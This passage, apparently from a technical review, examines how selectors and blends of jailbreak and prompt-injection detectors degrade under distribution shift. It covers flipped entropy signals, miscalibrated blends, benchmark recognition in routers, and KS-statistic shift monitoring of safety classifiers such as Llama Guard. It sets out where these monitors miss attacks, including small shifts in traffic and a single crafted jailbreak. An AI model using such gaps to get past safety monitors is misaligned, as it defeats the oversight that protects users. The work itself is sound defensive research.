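The hybrid defence of Abouzaid and colleagues uses high entropy as a warning sign. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) studied a related signal, how entropy changes over the course of a prompt, and found that harmful prompts shift it in opposite directions in different models.

They took a layer about two-thirds of the way through each model and applied the model's final output step to it. This gives a rough prediction of the next token at every position in the prompt, and each prediction has an entropy. Their monotonicity score is the share of steps from one position to the next at which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. If the entropy runs 6, 5, 5.5, 4, 3, it falls at three of the four steps, so the score is 0.75 in a model where falling entropy is typical of harmful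 prompts.

Falling entropy indicated a harmful prompt in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, but rising entropy indicated one in Gemma-7b. Another measure of the trend, which compares every pair of positions rather than only neighbours, had an average AUROC of 0.798 in Llama and 0.796 in Gemma when scored in each model's own direction. Reversing a score turns an AUROC of *a* into 1 − *a*, so an operator who moved a selector from Llama to Gemma without reversing this signal would get an AUROC of 0.204 from it, much worse than ignoring the signal.

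Retraining the selector on Gemma would fix this, but the direction may change even within one model. Nikolenko and colleagues warn that further fine-tuning can shift it, so operators may need to re-estimate it from time to time. The choice of layer also matters. In Gemma, the same measure fell from 0.796 at the chosen layer to 0.458 at the last one.

The signal's performance also depends on which harmless prompts the test includes. Against ordinary harmless prompts, monotonicity had an AUROC of 0.941 in Llama, 0.941 in Qwen3 and 0.759 in Gemma. Against harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, these figures fell to 0.348, 0.347 and 0.436.

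Overlap between the two groups, which Nikolenko and colleagues give as the reason for the fall, would by itself lower the AUROC only to 0.5. Values below 0.5 mean that the harmless look-alikes tended to show the supposed attack pattern more strongly than the harmful prompts did. With Llama and one set of harmful prompts, the AUROC was 0.09, so the look-alike had the higher score in about 91% of pairs. The signal may partly reflect a prompt's length or format. Nikolenko and colleagues list prompt length among the influences on entropy, but leave a comparison with a simple length-based detector to future work.

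A selector trained on the ordinary prompts would learn to treat this signal as almost perfect. It would then misclassify, with high confidence, many harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

### Confidence on different scales

New inputs can also make the detectors' probabilities incomparable, which distorts a blend. Suppose two detectors with equal weights receive a new kind of attack. One cannot recognise it but still outputs 0.02, and the other outputs 0.80. The blend is 0.41, which misses the attack at a threshold of 0.5. If the first detector had output a less confident 0.30, the blend would have been 0.55. This can happen even if both detectors were well calibrated on the training data, because calibration describes an average over one set of inputs.

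Researchers have measured this problem in systems that find objects in photographs. Each object detector proposes boxes with confidence scores, and a common way to combine detectors is to keep the most confident box wherever several overlap. This rule usually selects an overconfident detector's box, even when another detector's box is more accurate. MoCaE (Mixture of Calibrated Experts) avoids this by first calibrating each detector against its measured performance. *A Comprehensive Survey of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that combining the detectors without this step brought no improvement and sometimes did harm. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that with calibration, accuracy rose by up to 2.5 points. The correction relies on past performance, so it could become outdated when the inputs change.

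A selector's estimates can also interfere with each other. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) describes a simulation in which a selector estimated each of four experts' chances of being right. One expert always guessed at random while the other three became more accurate. When a softmax tied the four estimates together, the calibration error for the random expert grew almost in step with the others' accuracy. Estimating each expert separately avoided the problem. An operator who upgrades three detectors could therefore end up with a worse estimate for the fourth, even after retraining the selector.

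Learned weights don't guarantee a calibrated blend either. In image segmentation, *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) found that gated blends were worse calibrated overall than plain ensembles. But the experts had not specialised, so weighting them differently could bring little benefit.

### Recognising the benchmark instead of the experts' strengths

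The hybrid defence's selector receives the dataset's name as a feature, but a selector can also infer the dataset from the text. *LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026) tests how well several selectors work on unfamiliar questions. These selectors choose which of nine general-purpose language models should answer a question, so they are not defences. The paper's own selector uses the internal activations of open models as they process the question to predict each candidate's chance of answering correctly.

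The questions came from three benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects), LiveCodeBench (programming) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (very hard research-level questions). In one test, the selectors were trained only on MMLU-Pro's science and technology questions and tested on its humanities and social science questions. In the other, they were trained without any HLE questions and tested on HLE. The table gives the accuracy of the chosen models and, in brackets, the loss in percentage points compared with the same selector trained on all three benchmarks.

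| Selector | New subjects | HLE withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Model activations | 88.15% (0.74) | 32.90% (11.43) |
| Separate network for each model | 86.53% (0.40) | 12.82% (26.20) |
| One shared network | 87.24% (1.26) | 30.86% (12.08) |
| Matrix factorisation | 81.87% (4.11) | 19.02% (22.61) |
| Nearest neighbours | 85.36% (0.43) | 23.43% (6.37) |
| GraphRouter | 85.61% (5.68) | 32.90% (17.06) |

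The activation-based selector lost about fifteen times as much on HLE as on the new subjects. HLE is harder as well as different, so the gap doesn't prove that the selector had merely learned to recognise the benchmarks, but there are signs that it partly had. On the usual test, which mixes all three benchmarks, its predictions had an average AUROC of 0.88. The selectors' accuracy was above 80% on MMLU-Pro and at most 50% on HLE, so recognising the source of a question would predict many of the right and wrong answers. That shortcut is useless within HLE, where the AUROC was 0.64 after training without HLE questions.

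The activation-based selector and GraphRouter also had exactly the same accuracy on HLE, 32.90% of 1,225 questions. This may be a coincidence, or both may have collapsed to choosing the same model for every question.

The losses may be overstated. Varshney and colleagues normally kept 15% of their 14,469 questions for testing, or about 2,170, but their comparison on new subjects used 3,503. Unless they made a special split, the fully trained selectors had been trained on many of these questions, which would inflate the reference scores. The comparison also used 1,225 HLE questions, more HLE questions than the usual test set could have contained.

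### When an expert changes

A selector can become outdated when its detectors are updated, even if the inputs stay the same. Suppose detector A caught 90% of encoded prompts during training and detector B caught 60%, so the selector sends encoded prompts to A. If an update lowers A's rate to 50%, the selector keeps sending them to A, although B would now do better. If an update instead raises B's rate to 95%, the system doesn't benefit, because encoded prompts still go to A.

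*Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (Saliencro, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a selector for general-purpose language models that chooses among LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a model. The selector predicts how much each additional adapter would reduce the error, and the system declines to answer when too much risk remains. When new adapters joined after calibration, the rate at which the system exceeded its error limit rose from 0.04 to 0.16.

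The direction of this result is plausible, but the numbers are not reliable. Saliencro and colleagues define the rate as a fraction of five runs, so it must be a multiple of 0.2, and neither 0.04 nor 0.16 is possible.

Some selectors are easier to keep up to date than others. Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, note that EmbedLLM, which learns a compact description of each model, needs retraining when a model is added. ICL-Router describes each model by its results on a small, representative set of queries, so adding a model only requires running it on those queries. The operator of a defence could similarly update a detector's description after every detector update by running the detector on a fixed set of attacks and harmless prompts.

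This would not protect the selector against new inputs. GraphRouter can also accept new models without retraining, yet it had the largest loss on new subjects in Varshney and colleagues' tests. In the hybrid defence, experts and signals can't be updated separately because both come from the same LLaMA model. One update to that model could change the experts' accuracy, the entropy threshold and the geometry at once.

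### A sudden mistake and a gradual one

As inputs drift, a hard selector's output jumps when it switches to a different expert. In a blend, the weights often flatten as inputs become less familiar, so experts that are wrong gradually gain influence.

Flattening the weights does more damage when there are more weak detectors. Suppose one detector gives an attack 0.95 and all the others give it 0.20. With equal weights, the blend is 0.45 for three detectors and 0.29 for eight, so both miss the attack at a threshold of 0.5. A hard selector uses only the detector with the largest weight, so it catches the attack only if that is the detector that gave 0.95, however small its lead.

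A comparison of image-based object detectors shows both the benefit of a learned blend and this weakness. Pavlitska, Stüven and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts*, trained one detector on daytime traffic scenes and another on night scenes, then trained a gate to weight them. The new groups of test images were scenes at dawn or dusk and scenes whose time of day the dataset lists as undefined. The table gives detection scores out of 100 for one pair of detectors. The ensemble keeps the boxes from both detectors and merges those that overlap.

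| System | Day | Night | Dawn or dusk | Undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day expert alone | 60.47 | 50.40 | 58.94 | 76.26 |
| Night expert alone | 51.26 | 54.79 | 52.30 | 67.81 |
| Fixed equal weights | 57.34 | 54.14 | 57.75 | 73.31 |
| Learned gate | 60.82 | 55.04 | 59.39 | 74.38 |
| Ensemble | 60.54 | 54.26 | 59.48 | 77.80 |

On day and night images, the gate gave most of the weight to the matching expert and slightly outperformed it. On undefined images, it spread the weight across both experts and did worse than the day expert alone. For all eight pairs of detectors that Pavlitska and colleagues tested, the gate beat the ensemble on the full test set but lost to it on undefined images. The gate still beat the better single expert on undefined images for six of the eight pairs, so spreading the weight is not always worse than using one expert.

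Two design choices probably made the flattening worse. The version in the table was trained with a penalty for confident weights. The gate also multiplies each detector's raw output by its weight before the system calculates the boxes, so balanced weights distort both sets of boxes. Blending attack probabilities would avoid this distortion.

Pavlitska and colleagues also trained the gate to recognise day and night directly. The best version scored 58.71 overall, compared with 58.95 for the best gate trained on the detection task. An ordinary test would therefore barely distinguish a selector that has learned to recognise the datasets from one that has learned which expert does better.

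### Calling more experts when the selector is unsure

A selector could use one expert when its weights are concentrated and several when they are spread evenly. *Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure* (Saliencro, Desai and colleagues, 2026) introduced such a method, CARE, also for adapters in general-purpose models. CARE admits experts from the highest weight down until their combined weight reaches a threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, weights of 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 admit two experts, and weights of 0.32, 0.27, 0.22 and 0.19 admit three. If the admitted experts' outputs differ widely, CARE can add up to two more.

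One experiment compared CARE with a system that always uses four experts, with CARE's threshold set so that it also used four on average. On familiar inputs, CARE's accuracy was 53.7% and the fixed system's was 52.8%. On harder or more ambiguous inputs, CARE scored 53.1% and the fixed system 50.3%. Varying the number of experts at random lowered accuracy on familiar inputs to 52.1%, so any gain depends on using more experts for the right inputs.

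There are several reasons to be cautious about the result under shift:

- Saliencro and colleagues built the shifted test to be "harder-and-flatter". Flat weights are exactly the condition that CARE detects, and real attacks may not produce them.
- Flatter weights make CARE admit more experts at a given threshold. To keep the average at four, it would need a lower threshold for the shifted inputs, and a deployed system wouldn't know in advance when to lower it.
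- The benchmark figures are suspiciously regular. One training method in the comparison, DoRA, scores exactly 0.6 points above another, LoRA, in all 24 results. Separate training runs would almost never produce this pattern, so other researchers need to repeat the experiments before anyone relies on them.

Even if the result holds, CARE would do little about a selector that is confident and wrong. When the selector gives one expert nearly all the weight, CARE may admit only that expert. There is then no disagreement to detect, so the disagreement check never adds another expert.

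Calling more experts also may not help when a selector is unsure, as Saliencro and colleagues argue in their other paper. If no detector can decode a new cipher, running all of them uses more compute and still misses the attack. More specialists would also tend to add false alarms in a defence such as RouteGuard, where any selected specialist can raise the alarm. CARE's approach suits a defence best when at least one unused detector is likely to recognise the input.

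### Preparing for wrong choices during training

Designers can also try to make a selector's wrong choices less harmful. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Teng, Li and Wen, 2026) describes a method for general-purpose language models whose layers each contain many experts. It keeps the same selection rule but, during training, gives extra weight to the errors of experts with high losses, so that experts outside the selector's first choices also become competent.

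To test this, they forced the model to use experts from the middle of the selector's ranking instead of the top.

| Model | Normal loss | Loss with forced wrong choices | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.187 | 7.249 | 4.062 |
| Robust training | 3.182 | 7.071 | 3.889 |

The increase in log loss is 4.3% smaller with robust training, but wrong choices still make the correct token about 49 times less likely on (geometric) average, compared with 58 times without it. On text from six sources absent from training, the average loss was 3.157 with robust training and 3.151 without it. Robust training did raise average scores on seven ordinary benchmarks, from 66.3% to 67.7% for the larger model, so it may be useful for other reasons.

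Zhang and colleagues' image classifiers benefited far more from a robust second-ranked expert. Their system had only four complete networks, and the attack they tested could change the selector's choice only by altering the image slightly. Forcing a language model to use middle-ranked experts throughout is a much harsher test. Neither result shows how a jailbreak detector, which may have no relevant training, would perform on inputs meant for a prompt injection detector.

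Another option is to train the selector for the worst domain instead of the average one. If L_g is the selector's average loss on domain g, ordinary training minimises the average of these losses, weighted by how common each domain is. Worst-case training instead minimises

the largest L_g over all training domains

Suppose one selector misses 2%, 2% and 14% of attacks in three equally common domains, and another misses 7%, 7% and 8%. The first is better under ordinary training, which minimises the average miss rate (6% against 7.3%). The second is better under worst-case training, which minimises the highest miss rate in any domain (8% against 14%).

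This guarantees that the second selector misses at most 8% on average, whatever the mixture of the three domains, as long as the attacks within each domain stay the same. It gives no guarantee for a fourth domain. Teng and colleagues build on an established version of this idea, Group DRO, but their groups are the experts inside the model, so their results don't test it across domains. The defences covered so far don't use it for their selectors either. Testing it on a new domain would require withholding one domain completely from training, then comparing both kinds of training on that domain.

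### Detecting the change and recalibrating

If an operator can't prevent drift, the next best thing is to notice it quickly. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests this on four safety classifiers, including Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. These classifiers are defences, but the paper doesn't study a selector over them.

The monitor compares a classifier's recent scores with a reference sample using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 90% of the reference scores are below 0.2 but only 60% of the recent ones are, the gap is at least 0.30. An alarm counted as a success only if it came after the shift began and the monitor raised no alarm on a matching stream with no shift. By this standard, the monitor detected 86.8% of the shifts. With a window of 100, the average delay was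 39.7 steps.

These shifts were unusually easy to detect because most of the shifted text was harmful and the reference text was harmless, so a working classifier's scores should differ greatly between the two. As Leong points out, the test measures a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. An alarm could mean that many attacks were arriving and the classifier was catching them all.

The monitor would have more trouble with a small stream of new attacks. If only a share f of the traffic changes, the true KS gap is f times what it would be if all of it changed, so it can't exceed 0.10 when 10% of the traffic changes. With a window of 100 and a large reference sample, chance alone produces a gap above about 0.14 in roughly 5% of windows. A longer window would make the small shift detectable but would delay the alarm. The monitor would miss a single carefully written jailbreak with either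 window length.

Comparing the verdicts of two models doesn't reliably fill this gap. Leong's disagreement-based method detected only 1 of 50 cases in which both models already judged the content harmful.

Once the monitor detects a shift, the operator could try to correct the classifier's uncertainty without retraining it. Conformal prediction does this by returning a set of possible labels, such as "safe", "harmful" or both. It uses labelled examples to decide how large the sets must be to contain the right label in, say, 90% of cases. The share of sets that do contain it is the *coverage*. The coverage guarantee relies on new inputs coming from the same distribution as the labelled examples, so it no longer applies after a shift.

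A weighted version gives each old example x a weight that reflects how much more common such inputs have become:

weight(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

Both densities are unknown and hard to estimate for text embeddings with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Estimation errors can put almost all the weight on a few examples. If one example out of 1,000 receives 90% of the weight, the correction depends almost entirely on it, and the program may still run without an error message.

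Leong found that the weighting step collapsed silently for three of the four classifiers. Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions before computing the weights raised coverage by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for ShieldGemma when the inputs changed over time. Leong did not repeat the coverage measurements for the other types of shift.

Recalibrating a detector can make its confidence comparable with the others' again, but the selector must still learn which detector handles the new inputs best. For that, the operator needs labelled examples of the new inputs and each detector's results on them. Until those are available, a fixed choice of detector or a fixed blend may be safer than the selector's weights.
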